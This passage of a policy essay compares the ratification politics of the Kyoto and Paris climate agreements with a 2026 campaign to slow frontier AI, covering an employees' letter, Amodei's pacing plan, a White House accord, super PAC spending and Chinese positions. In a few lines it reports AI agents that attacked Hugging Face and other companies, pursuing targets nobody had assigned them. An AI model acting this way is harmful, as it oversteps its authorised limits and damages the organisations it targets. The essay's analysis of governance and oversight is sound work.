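The most persistent opponent was the Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group for oil, coal, car and other companies. Its chief executive later said it had met members of Congress every week and worked with Byrd and Hagel to gather votes. The coalition told the public that the science was too uncertain to justify binding limits, although its own scientists had advised it in December 1995 that the main arguments against human-caused warming were wrong. After the vote, it joined other trade associations in a $13 million advertising campaign with the slogan "It's not global and it won't work".

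The senators were less united than the vote suggested. Hagel doubted that warming was a problem. Byrd thought human activity was probably changing the climate and wanted a treaty that covered everyone. John Kerry, a Massachusetts Democrat, voted yes after concluding that "the same compliance period" would give poorer countries a few extra years to meet their commitments. Byrd agreed that the limits needn't be equal, but he wouldn't accept a promise by developing countries to negotiate later. Kerry also wanted companies to be able to trade emission permits across borders, which Hagel opposed. A treaty that satisfied Byrd might have won many of the 95 votes, but probably not Hagel's.

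### Why Clinton never sent Kyoto to the Senate

Governments adopted the protocol in December 1997. Industrial countries agreed to cut their combined emissions to at least 5% below the 1990 level in 2008–2012, with a 7% cut for the United States. The protocol set no limits for developing countries, so it failed the Senate's first condition.

American negotiators could hardly have won that point at Kyoto, because the United States had agreed at a 1995 conference in Berlin that the coming talks would set no new commitments for developing countries. Those countries had a strong argument for the exemption, because industrial countries had caused most of the warming so far and the average American still emitted about seven times as much carbon dioxide as the average Chinese person. According to the National Security Archive, the international and domestic demands on the Clinton White House conflicted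 most over this exemption.

Schelling's theory suggests that a hostile Senate should have helped American negotiators win better terms. They did get permission for emissions trading, but the Senate's warning on developing countries came two years too late. The Senate also demanded commitments that China and India refused to make, so in Putnam's terms the win-sets didn't overlap.

The second condition was harder to judge because nobody had defined "serious harm". Official forecasts put American emissions in 2010 about a third above the 1990 level, so a 7% cut from 1990 meant a cut of about 30% from the forecast level. The White House thought this would cost $7–12 billion a year if companies could buy permits abroad. A study funded by the Global Climate Coalition put the cost at $2,700 for a family of four. An economist who worked on some of the coalition's studies later admitted that the studies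 had left out much of the cost of doing nothing.

Clinton's administration signed the protocol in November 1998 but said it wouldn't submit it to the Senate until important developing countries took part. Some room for a deal remained. After Kyoto, Byrd had declined to join threats to kill the treaty and hoped that further talks would make it global, according to GENI, a group that promotes renewable energy. But talks in Buenos Aires that November failed to bring in the large developing countries, and Clinton was fighting impeachment. By not submitting the protocol, he avoided a recorded defeat like the Senate's rejection of the test ban treaty a year later.

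President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in March 2001. He argued that it would cost too much and that exempting developing countries was unfair, according to Physics Today's *Russia to Ratify Climate Protocol* (2004). Officials' talking points for a meeting with the Global Climate Coalition that June included the line "POTUS rejected Kyoto, in part, based on input from you". This is good evidence that the coalition influenced the decision, but the officials may have been flattering the group, and the Senate's position alone gave Bush enough reason to reject the protocol.

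The senators' main objection has held up well. Hagel predicted that China would overtake the United States as the largest emitter by 2015, and it did so in about 2006. He also cited a draft government study that found that restricting six American industries would mostly move their output and emissions to countries without limits, a problem called leakage. But the resolution didn't solve that problem either, because it kept the United States, the largest industrial emitter, out of the protocol and didn't bring China in.

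### How Russia acquired a veto

According to the United Nations record of the treaty, the Kyoto Protocol could enter into force only after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrial countries that together accounted for at least 55% of all industrial countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The first condition was easy to meet because developing countries counted towards the 55 and gave up nothing by ratifying.

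The United States accounted for 36.1% of those 1990 emissions, the European Union for 24.2%, Russia for 17.4%, Japan for 8.5% and Australia for 2.1%. No country could block the protocol alone, because even without the United States the others accounted for 63.9%. After Bush's decision, however, the protocol could not take effect if countries accounting for more than another 8.9 percentage points stayed out.

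| Who stays out | Share that remains | Can the protocol enter into force? |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 82.6% | Yes |
| United States | 63.9% | Yes |
| United States and Japan | 55.4% | Yes, just |
| United States, Japan and Australia | 53.3% | No |
| United States and Russia | 46.5% | No |

Australia announced in 2002 that it wouldn't ratify, so either Japan or Russia could now block the protocol. Japan ratified that June. By 2004 the industrial countries that had ratified accounted for 44.2% of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions, and only the United States or Russia emitted enough to bring the total to the required 55%. Bush had given Russia this power without consulting anyone who would bear the consequences.

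Negotiators chose the 55% rule to reassure each industrial country that it wouldn't have to restrict its companies while most of its competitors faced no limits. A threshold of 44% would have let the protocol take effect without Russia, but it would have given countries less reassurance. A similar rule for AI, based on each country's share of computing power, would give the United States a veto at almost any threshold, because it has so much of the world's total.

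### What Russia got for its vote

Russia had little to lose by ratifying the Kyoto Protocol. It only had to keep its emissions no higher than in 1990, and they had fallen by roughly a third since then because its economy collapsed after the Soviet Union ended. It could sell the unused part of its allowance to countries that exceeded theirs. Carnegie Endowment (2004) estimated that these sales could earn Russia billions of dollars, though the United States, the largest likely buyer, had withdrawn.

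Russia won its first concession in 2001, when governments settled the Kyoto Protocol's detailed rules in Marrakesh. Countries could count some of the carbon their forests absorbed toward their emissions targets, and Russia persuaded the others to raise its limit from about 18 million to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year.

Russia stood to gain more from joining the World Trade Organization (WTO), which required the EU's agreement. European officials treated ratification of the Kyoto Protocol as an implied condition, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russia Takes First Steps Toward Joining Kyoto Treaty*. On 21 May 2004 the EU approved Russia's terms for joining the WTO, after settling for a gradual rise in the low gas prices Russian factories paid. BuildingGreen's *Russia Tentatively Commits to Kyoto* (2004) reported that Putin said the same day that the EU "has met us halfway" and that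 this would help Kyoto.

Putin still declined to promise ratification. He said it wasn't completely certain that the Duma, the lower house of parliament, would agree, but the environmental group Bellona pointed out that the party supporting him held two thirds of its seats. This was the weak form of the tied-hands tactic that Putnam described, since few people believed the Duma could stop Putin. The more serious opposition was in the Kremlin. Andrei Illarionov, Putin's economic adviser, said the protocol would doom Russia to poverty and at one point compared it to Auschwitz. A European commissioner suspected that some of this hostility was meant to get Russia more in return for ratifying.

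The Duma approved the protocol in October by 334 votes to 73. One member of the main pro-Kremlin party praised the "financial possibilities" it offered, according to Deutsche Welle's *Russia Ratifies Kyoto Protocol*. Putin signed the law on 4 November, and the protocol entered into force on 16 February 2005, more than seven years after governments adopted it.

The EU agreed to Russia's entry into the WTO in exchange for a ratification that required almost no change in Russia's emissions. That could still be a sensible trade, because without Russia's ratification, Japan, Canada and the European countries would have had no binding limits under the protocol. Russia had to wait much longer for its side of the deal, because other WTO members also had to approve its application. It joined only in 2012.

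### A text for a president without a Senate

In 2015 American negotiators sought a non-binding accord because they knew that neither two thirds of the Senate nor majorities in both houses of Congress would approve another binding one like Kyoto, according to Just Security's *The last-minute “correction” that might have saved the Paris climate accord*. The Paris Agreement's binding duties were mostly procedural. Each country must submit an emissions target every five years and report on its progress. Obama's lawyers thought he could accept these duties through an executive agreement, relying on the 1992 convention and existing laws.

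The new approach also addressed the old dispute over developing countries by having them submit targets too. Obama and Xi had made this easier in November 2014 by announcing their national targets together. The Paris Agreement met Byrd's demand that developing countries start at the same time as everyone else, but it did not include the binding limits he had insisted on.

The bargain nearly failed on the last day of the talks. Secretary of State John Kerry, who had voted for the Byrd–Hagel resolution as a senator, led the American delegation, which found a problem in Article 4.4 of the final draft. The article said that developed countries "shall" continue to take the lead by adopting emissions targets for their whole economies, while developing countries "should" do more. In treaty language, "shall" usually creates a legal duty and "should" doesn't.

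E&E News' *How the world solved the ‘shall’ crisis* gives two reasons why the Americans objected to the word "shall". It would have restored the strict division between rich and poor countries, and it would have made developed countries' cuts legally binding, which would have sent the agreement to a Republican-controlled Senate. Kerry said the United States couldn't support the deal unless the word changed.

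Reopening the text was risky, because India and others also wanted changes. French officials, who were running the conference, instead treated "shall" as a typing error and presented "should" as a technical correction. A spokesman for one group of developing countries told Third World Network that the group had been satisfied with the draft's balance and was shocked by the American objection. The Democratic Republic of Congo's lead negotiator said "nobody's buying that", according to Quartz's *A single word almost wrecked the landmark Paris climate-change agreement*. But nobody formally objected, and the conference adopted the agreement that evening, 12 December.

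The Senate's hostility helped American negotiators more in Paris than it had at Kyoto. After Kyoto, other governments had good reason to believe American warnings that the Senate would block an agreement. In Paris they could also resolve the problem by changing one word, whereas in 1997 they would have had to persuade China and India to accept binding limits.

The Paris Agreement took effect less than 11 months after it was adopted. To do so, it needed at least 55 countries with at least 55% of global emissions to join. Emissions from China and other developing countries counted towards that 55%, which they had not under Kyoto. The United States and China both joined on 3 September 2016. The other countries produced about 62% of emissions, so they could have met the threshold without either of them, and no single country could demand concessions for joining, as Russia had with Kyoto.

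### Two exits from Paris and one return

Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, warned before Obama joined the Paris Agreement that "the next president could simply tear it up", according to the American Institute of Physics. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the agreement prevented members from giving notice in their first three years and made them wait a year after giving it, so the withdrawal didn't take effect until the day after the 2020 election. Biden rejoined within weeks of taking office. When Trump returned, the three-year period had already passed, so he only had to wait the one year.

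| President | Action | Notice to the UN | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | Joined Paris | 3 September 2016 | 4 November 2016 |
| Trump | Left Paris | 4 November 2019 | 4 November 2020 |
| Biden | Rejoined Paris | 20 January 2021 | 19 February 2021 |
| Trump | Left Paris again | 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 |
| Trump | Left the 1992 convention | 27 February 2026 | 27 February 2027 |

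The last withdrawal, recorded in the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026), followed Trump's order to leave 66 international organisations and treaties, according to the World Resources Institute's *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC* (2026). It may be the hardest to reverse. Only members of the 1992 convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin the convention first. Some lawyers think the Senate's 1992 consent would still be enough, while others think rejoining would need a new two-thirds vote.

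Domestic law also mattered more than American membership in the Paris Agreement. Biden promised to cut emissions to 50–52% below the 2005 level by 2030, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. To meet that target, he relied largely on clean energy subsidies that Congress passed in 2022. Congress cut many of those subsidies in July 2025, six months before the second American withdrawal from the agreement took effect.

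No other country has followed the United States in leaving the Paris Agreement. When it left in January 2026, the only other countries outside the agreement were Iran, Libya and Yemen, which had never ratified it. The agreement requires so little that a reluctant government has little to gain by leaving.

### What the two agreements did to emissions

Igor Shishlov and colleagues found in 2016 that all 36 countries that remained bound by Kyoto's emissions limits through the end of 2012 had met them, though nine had to buy credits from abroad. That count excludes the United States, which never joined, and Canada, which withdrew when it was far above its limit. Much of the total reduction came from the economic collapse in Eastern Europe, which mostly happened before Kyoto.

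Researchers have therefore estimated what would have happened without the protocol. In 2012, Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated that its limits reduced emissions by about 7% within the countries that accepted them. But they found no reduction in those countries' carbon footprints, which include the emissions from producing imported goods. If a country cuts its own emissions from 100 to 93 and imports goods whose production emits 7 more, its footprint is still 100. This finding supports the senators' fear of leakage, but China's entry into the WTO in 2001 also increased imports in those years, and its effect is hard to separate from Kyoto's.

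A 2019 study by Nada Maamoun also found a reduction of about 7%, by comparing each country's emissions with a weighted average of those of similar countries without limits. A 2017 study by Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler used a related method and found little evidence of any effect. The results depend heavily on which countries serve as the comparison. Countries that accepted limits may also have been the most likely to cut emissions anyway. Kyoto probably reduced emissions a little in the countries it bound, but it had much less effect on global emissions.

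Paris is harder to assess because almost every country joined, leaving no group for comparison. In 2015, Climate Action Tracker, a research group, estimated that the policies then in force would lead to 3.6 °C of warming by 2100. By 2025, its estimate had fallen to 2.6 °C. Part of the improvement came from cheaper solar panels and batteries. Their prices would probably have fallen without the agreement, though national targets may have helped by creating demand. Global emissions were still rising in 2024.

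### Depth or participation

| | Kyoto Protocol | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Binding limits for industrial countries only | Targets that each country chooses, with no duty to meet them |
| Participation | 192 members, but fewer than 40 with limits | Nearly every country, each with a target |
| Durability | No limits after 2020 | Still in force after two American exits |

*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argued that governments often comply with treaties because they have written ones that require little more than they would have done anyway. A high rate of compliance may therefore be weak evidence that a treaty has succeeded. The paper accepted that governments mostly keep their treaties without much enforcement, but disputed other scholars' conclusion that enforcement matters little. It used "depth" to mean how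 far a treaty makes governments depart from what they would have done without it.

Suppose a country would save $1 billion by breaking a shallow treaty and $20 billion by breaking a deep one, and that the only penalty is embarrassment, which its government would pay $2 billion to avoid. It will keep the shallow treaty and break the deep one. Someone who saw only its compliance with the shallow treaty might conclude that the deep one needs no enforcement. Later research on a set of environmental agreements found a correlation of 0.74 between depth and enforcement, so governments tend to include more enforcement when they demand more of one another. The correlation doesn't prove that the enforcement works.

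Canada's behaviour fits the argument. Under Kyoto's rules, a country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess, plus 30% of it, in the next period. Canada avoided this penalty by leaving the protocol. Japan and Russia stayed but refused limits for the second period, from 2013 to 2020. Countries were so slow to ratify the amendment setting those limits that it entered into force on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended.

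Defenders of Paris reply that an agreement that requires little at first can become stricter once everyone has joined. Governments get used to reporting their emissions, technology becomes cheaper, and companies that profit from clean energy begin to lobby for stricter targets. The best precedent is the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members first agreed to halve their use of the main chemicals, and three years later agreed to phase them out. But Montreal also restricted trade with non-members, and companies were developing substitutes, so it is only partial evidence that an agreement can become stricter without enforcement.

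The Paris Agreement requires each new target to go further than the last, but no one can punish a country whose target is weak. Most governments missed the February 2025 deadline for their third round of targets, and later that year the UN Environment Programme found that the new targets had barely changed its forecast of warming.

In 1998, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom proposed starting with the few countries that want a deep agreement and admitting others when they are ready to accept its terms. That way, reluctant countries can't weaken the terms at the start. Kyoto's binding limits also began with a smaller group, but that group shrank. Countries outside it faced no penalty, and members could escape their limits by leaving or by refusing new ones.

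## The 2026 campaign to slow frontier AI, and its opponents in Washington and Beijing

Oil, coal and car companies led the American campaign against the Kyoto Protocol. By contrast, in July 2026 more than a thousand people working for the leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop a way to slow the technology down, and two of those companies endorsed the request. But some of the industry's executives and investors were paying to elect politicians who favour light regulation, and neither Trump nor the Chinese government wanted a slowdown.

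### What the employees asked for

The letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came out on 28 July with 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* (2026). Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported it, Reuters reported. The signatories wrote that AI companies may be close to automating their own research, which could speed up progress until nobody can understand or control the resulting systems. Governments and companies might then need more time, but each is under pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore wanted Washington to back an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

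In their open letter, frontier lab employees asked for the tools to slow AI development, but not for a slowdown yet. The tools might include a way to check how much computing power a laboratory uses for training, or a procedure for deciding when a slowdown should begin and end. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thought this modest request attracted people who disagree about how great the danger is. He also quoted Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wants much stronger action and found the wording too soft. Soares wrote that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge was safe, the authorities would close it at once.

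Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed the letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it as companies, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording. One count, which thezvi reproduced, used LinkedIn employee numbers and estimated that about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Elon Musk's xAI was the most conspicuous absence.

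Dean Ball, who signed as OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thought an agreement could begin with the United States and China, and perhaps other countries those two could easily sway. That is close to Trump's preference for a two-power deal, though Trump hasn't agreed to slow anything down.

### Amodei's plan, and who agreed with it

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow the improvement of their models now, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had gone after targets nobody had assigned to them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

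In 2023 he saw little point in a slowdown, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Researchers can now study deception and cheating in current models, so he thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's, so they could check how it trains models as well as the finished product. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of development. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

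Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, a step it could take alone. Companies that agreed on limits among themselves might break American antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to restrict their output together. Amodei accepts that such coordination will need government support, so the companies can't avoid Washington with a private deal.

Altman said he agreed about pacing and would bring evaluators into OpenAI too. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support, according to the newsletter writer Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that he hadn't backed any specific policy. He later said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to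 Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Keeping a model from the public wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the agents were still in a test.

The companies also disagree about open models, which anyone can download and run. Days before the employees' letter, other leading companies signed a statement in favour of such models, but Anthropic didn't, as the programmer Simon Willison noted. Anthropic said it had never wanted to ban them, but warned that attackers could misuse them. Open models also make pacing harder, because a developer can't take back a model once people have downloaded it.

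In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) asked for an American law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and a wider power to pace frontier AI. Amodei is the best-known advocate of slowing down, but he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and therefore opposes treaties that would stop development altogether.

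### A White House accord with no speed limit

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that Trump called it "morally binding", though it created no new legal duties. Each company promised four things:

- controls on its models during training and use, including controls to stop them from hacking other systems
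- an internal team to check that those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the rest.

The accord lets each company choose its auditor and doesn't set a common test (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). But the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

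Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a significant positive step". He could support it without agreeing with Amodei about the pace of development, because none of its four promises limits how quickly a company improves its models. If auditors find that a company's controls work, the accord gives them no reason to tell it to slow down. The accord is therefore weak evidence that the six companies would accept an international limit.

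### What the election money was for

AI companies' political spending may be a better guide to what they want than their public statements, which are easy to make. Much of this spending goes through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Before the midterm elections, AI companies and a few of their leaders and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

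Two networks did most of the spending, and they were on opposite sides.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | Anthropic, Amodei and other advocates of AI safety |
| What it wants | Light national regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
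| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

The last two rows come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). OpenAI endorsed a letter about slowing AI while Brockman, its president, was one of the largest donors to the network, which wants light regulation. Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million in September, according to a New York Times report cited in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

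The AI-linked political networks mainly disagreed about whether one national system should override state AI laws, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. So a donor could want Washington to negotiate with China and still dislike having 50 sets of state rules. But legislators elected with Leading the Future's help may be less willing to pass a strict law to carry out an international AI agreement.

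*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of Federal Election Commission filings for The Intercept, is the most detailed account of the spending. The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, in which parties choose their candidates, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Of that, $21.3 million was spent supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written a New York bill to regulate AI. He lost in June. Only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested races in the general election.

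Leading the Future's 41 winners don't show that its spending works, since many were in safe seats. In the general election, it spent the most supporting Darline Graham, a Republican in South Carolina, who lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Brad Carson, a founder of Public First, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". He exaggerated, because several Republicans his side supported also lost, and the Democrats' large gains had many causes besides AI.

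The filings are also incomplete. Leading the Future passed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group says this broke disclosure rules. It also has a nonprofit arm that doesn't have to name its donors. Lobbying reports are even harder to interpret, because companies must disclose what they spend and which issues they raise, but not which side they argued. An entry about AI legislation could describe a meeting for or against limiting the speed of AI development.

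### The case against slowing down

Many opponents of AI treaties have no money at stake. McBride and Thierer (2025) set out the main arguments against such treaties in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, published in the legal publication Lawfare 18 months before the employees' letter. They think that the United States leads in AI, that this lead strengthens its security and economy, and that accepting binding limits would be foolish. They argue that China and Russia have no plans to stop and would use any American restraint to catch up. They also expect authoritarian governments to sign agreements and then cheat when their security is at stake.

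The fear about China is a stronger argument against the United States slowing down alone, which the employees didn't propose, than against a mutual limit. Its strength against a mutual limit depends on whether Americans could detect cheating. The Soviet Union secretly broke the ban on biological weapons, which had no inspectors, but missile silos were much harder to hide from satellites. That record is a reason to refuse an agreement that nobody can check, but it doesn't support the claim that agreements "will never bind illiberal nations".

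McBride and Thierer doubt that anyone could verify compliance with an AI agreement. Inspectors would need deep access to models, data and code, which companies guard for commercial reasons and governments for security. Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised evaluators this kind of access, so companies are more willing than McBride and Thierer expected. But an American company that lets in an American research group might still refuse a Chinese inspector, and an international agreement would need a way to deal with that.

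They also expect more countries and companies to be able to train powerful systems as the cost falls. If a dangerous system cost $1 billion to train today and the price halved every year, it would cost about $31 million in five years. A limit that relied on watching a few large data centres would miss more developers over time. This weakens the case for a permanent agreement more than the case for a temporary one, and Amodei wants only an extra year or two.

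McBride and Thierer distrust international bodies partly because of differences over values. People within one country don't agree on what a "safe" or "fair" model is, and McBride and Thierer fear that foreign governments would push the United States to give up some of its protection for free speech. They also think countries with weaker AI industries are using European regulation and UN proposals to hold back American companies. A deal between only the United States and China would avoid most of these problems, but it would rely entirely on the Chinese government, which they trust least. A wider agreement would include friendly governments, but it would also involve the regulators they want to keep out.

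Their dismissal of the dangers has held up less well. In January 2025 they wrote that recent research found AI unlikely to create new chemical, biological or nuclear threats. AI agents have since attacked other companies without instructions, a risk they didn't discuss. Someone who accepts all their doubts about treaties could still think the risk of doing nothing has grown.

Other critics worry about who would control the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that competition pushes companies into taking risks, but doesn't want the industry to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A group of leading companies that set a speed limit could also use it to stop smaller rivals from catching up. Karpf's objection supports public regulation, so it counts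 much more against a private deal than against a treaty. Some of the letter's opponents instead fear that governments would use an international system to seize too much control of the technology.

### Whose assets would lose value

In *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (2021), the political scientists Jeff Colgan, Jessica Green and Thomas Hale explain climate politics as a struggle between owners of assets that cause warming, such as coal plants and oil fields, and owners of assets that warming threatens, such as farms and houses on the coast. Strict climate policy would make the first group's assets less valuable. Each group fights harder the more it expects to lose, and hardest when it could lose everything. A coal company that might disappear will resist such a policy more fiercely than a large manufacturer facing a higher electricity bill, even if the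 policy would cost the manufacturer more in total.

This theory predicts that chip makers will be among the strongest opponents of a limit on AI computing power. Nvidia earns most of its revenue from chips for data centres, so a cap on new data centres would cut its sales directly. Its record partly fits the prediction. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump in 2025 to let the company sell advanced chips to China, and Nvidia later signed an accord that doesn't restrict its sales. But Nvidia isn't among the biggest donors to the super PAC Leading the Future that HR NEWS names, and it may not need to be, since Huang can speak to the president himself.

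Investors in data centres have more mixed interests. If an agreement limited only the training of new models, their data centres could still run existing ones for paying customers. A cap on new construction might even make existing centres more valuable. Investors would lose most if an agreement limited total computing power, or if they had borrowed heavily to build for one customer who then stopped training. The theory therefore predicts that they will care more about the type of limit than about whether there is one.

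A simple version of the theory predicts that AI laboratories will fight limits hardest, because they own the models that would be restricted, yet Anthropic has asked for limits. One explanation is that slowing development protects the leading company. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to develop and earns $1 billion a month until a rival overtakes it. If the rival does so after 6 months, the developer loses $4 billion. If a limit delays the rival until month 18, the developer makes $8 billion. Investors in a start-up that hopes to catch up have the opposite interest, which may help explain why a venture capital firm leads the opposition to limits.

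Amodei may also believe that AI is dangerous, and an accident could ruin his company along with everything else. The two motives are hard to tell apart while Anthropic is ahead. If the company still wanted a speed limit after a rival had overtaken it, that would be stronger evidence that he fears the danger.

Those whose assets AI threatens are less organised. They include hospitals with vulnerable networks, workers who might lose their jobs, and people living near new data centres. According to HR NEWS, electricity bills cause much of the opposition to data centres, and a treaty on dangerous models wouldn't lower them. These groups may vote for the same candidates as the AI safety movement without caring much about an agreement with China.

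### Eleven Republican senators

Democrats gained nine Senate seats in November and will have a 56–44 majority when the new Congress begins in January 2027, according to KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026). The 56 include two independents who sit with them. Democrats also won at least 259 of the 435 House seats, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026).

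| What has to pass | Senate votes needed | Republicans needed if all 56 Democrats vote yes |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty, with all 100 senators voting | 67 | 11 |
| Treaty, with three Republicans absent | 65 | 9 |
| Law that the president will sign | 60 to end debate, then a majority | 4 |
| Law over the president's veto | 67 | 11 |

In the outgoing Senate, the same treaty would have needed 20 Republican votes. Eleven Republicans is fewer than the 13 who voted for New START in 2010, but 11 would be enough only if every Democrat voted for the treaty. If five Democrats opposed it, the treaty would need 16 Republicans.

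The president also has to want a treaty, because only he can submit it to the Senate and ratify it afterwards. A Democratic Congress can't make Trump do either. If Congress passed an AI safety bill instead and he vetoed it, Democrats would need 31 House Republicans as well as the 11 senators to override him. Before the election he threatened to veto everything a Democratic Congress passed, though he later said he might work with Democrats on healthcare.

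If Trump signed a treaty with Xi and campaigned for it, Republicans who distrust China might accept his judgement more readily than a Democrat's, as the research on hawks and doves predicts. If he persuaded 30 Republicans, he would need only 37 of the 56 Democrats. Some Democrats might refuse to deny him a success, but they would have to explain that to voters who worry about AI.

Two thirds of voters in NBC's November exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. The Daily Caller News Foundation also cited exit polling in which 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. But HR NEWS reported that other polls had found voters didn't rank AI high among the issues that decide their votes. Both findings can be true, because people who call AI a major factor may still care more about prices or healthcare.

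Earlier polls dealt more directly with slowing AI development. In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults to choose between rules for AI safety and faster development, and 80% wanted the rules even if AI developed more slowly. That autumn, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits, surveyed 2,000 adults and found that 64% wanted superhuman AI either delayed until developers prove it safe or never built. None of these polls measured support for an agreement with China, or what people would give up for one. The Senate can also reject an agreement that the public supports, as it did with the nuclear test ban.

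### Beijing's rejection, and what lies behind it

According to Alberto, Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, described the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance and "exclude China from the global AI governance system". Alberto also attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi, which would be unusual because Chinese leaders normally let spokesmen and newspapers reply to foreign executives.

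The essay gave Beijing good reason to be suspicious. Amodei wrote that pacing would give companies time without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". He also wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. If both countries slowed equally on those terms, China would stay behind and be unable to buy the hardware it needs to catch up.

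Xi's call in Shenzhen for human control of AI leaves room for some limits, even if China rejects this plan. The leadership might accept limits that it helped design or that came with access to chips. Several groups inside China would have reasons to support or resist such an agreement.

| Group | What it does | What a limit might mean for it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign ministry | Conducts diplomacy on AI | More influence for China over international rules |
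| Cyberspace Administration | Regulates AI services offered to the public | More authority at home |
| Industry ministry and the state planning commission | Promote AI, chips and data centres | Slower growth and missed targets |
| Military and Ministry of State Security | Use AI for weapons, intelligence and cyber operations | Foreign inspectors near secret work |
| Provincial and city governments | Subsidise local companies and data centres | Idle buildings and lost investment |
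| Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and other developers | Build models and sell AI services | A lasting gap behind American rivals |
| Huawei and other chip makers | Supply Chinese alternatives to Nvidia | Fewer sales, especially if American chips return |

The last column is mostly inferred from each group's work. It suggests that the most obvious concession the United States could offer in return for an agreement, looser controls on chips, could divide Chinese companies. Alibaba and ByteDance want the best chips they can get, but Huawei benefits when they can't buy them from Nvidia, and officials who want China to make its own chips have reason to protect Huawei. In 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying an Nvidia chip that Washington had agreed to let them have. Loosening the controls might therefore win an American president less in Beijing than he expects, even if it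 is politically difficult for him at home.

Outsiders can't measure how strong any of these groups is. China has no equivalent of the FEC filings, and the Standing Committee's formal vote comes too late to show who lost the argument. An engineer who wanted a slowdown would risk much more by signing a public letter in Hangzhou than in San Francisco, so Chinese employees' silence doesn't show that they disagree with their American counterparts.

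Foreign analysts have to rely on indirect signs, such as which ministry sends officials to the talks, what new regulations require, and which scientists the leadership invites to speak. Some of China's most respected computer scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, have signed statements with Western colleagues warning about the loss of control over AI. The government let them sign, which suggests that the subject isn't forbidden. That doesn't show whether Yao could persuade a general or a provincial party secretary to accept a limit on AI.

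## Draft treaties to halt superintelligence: a US–China core and the countries outside it

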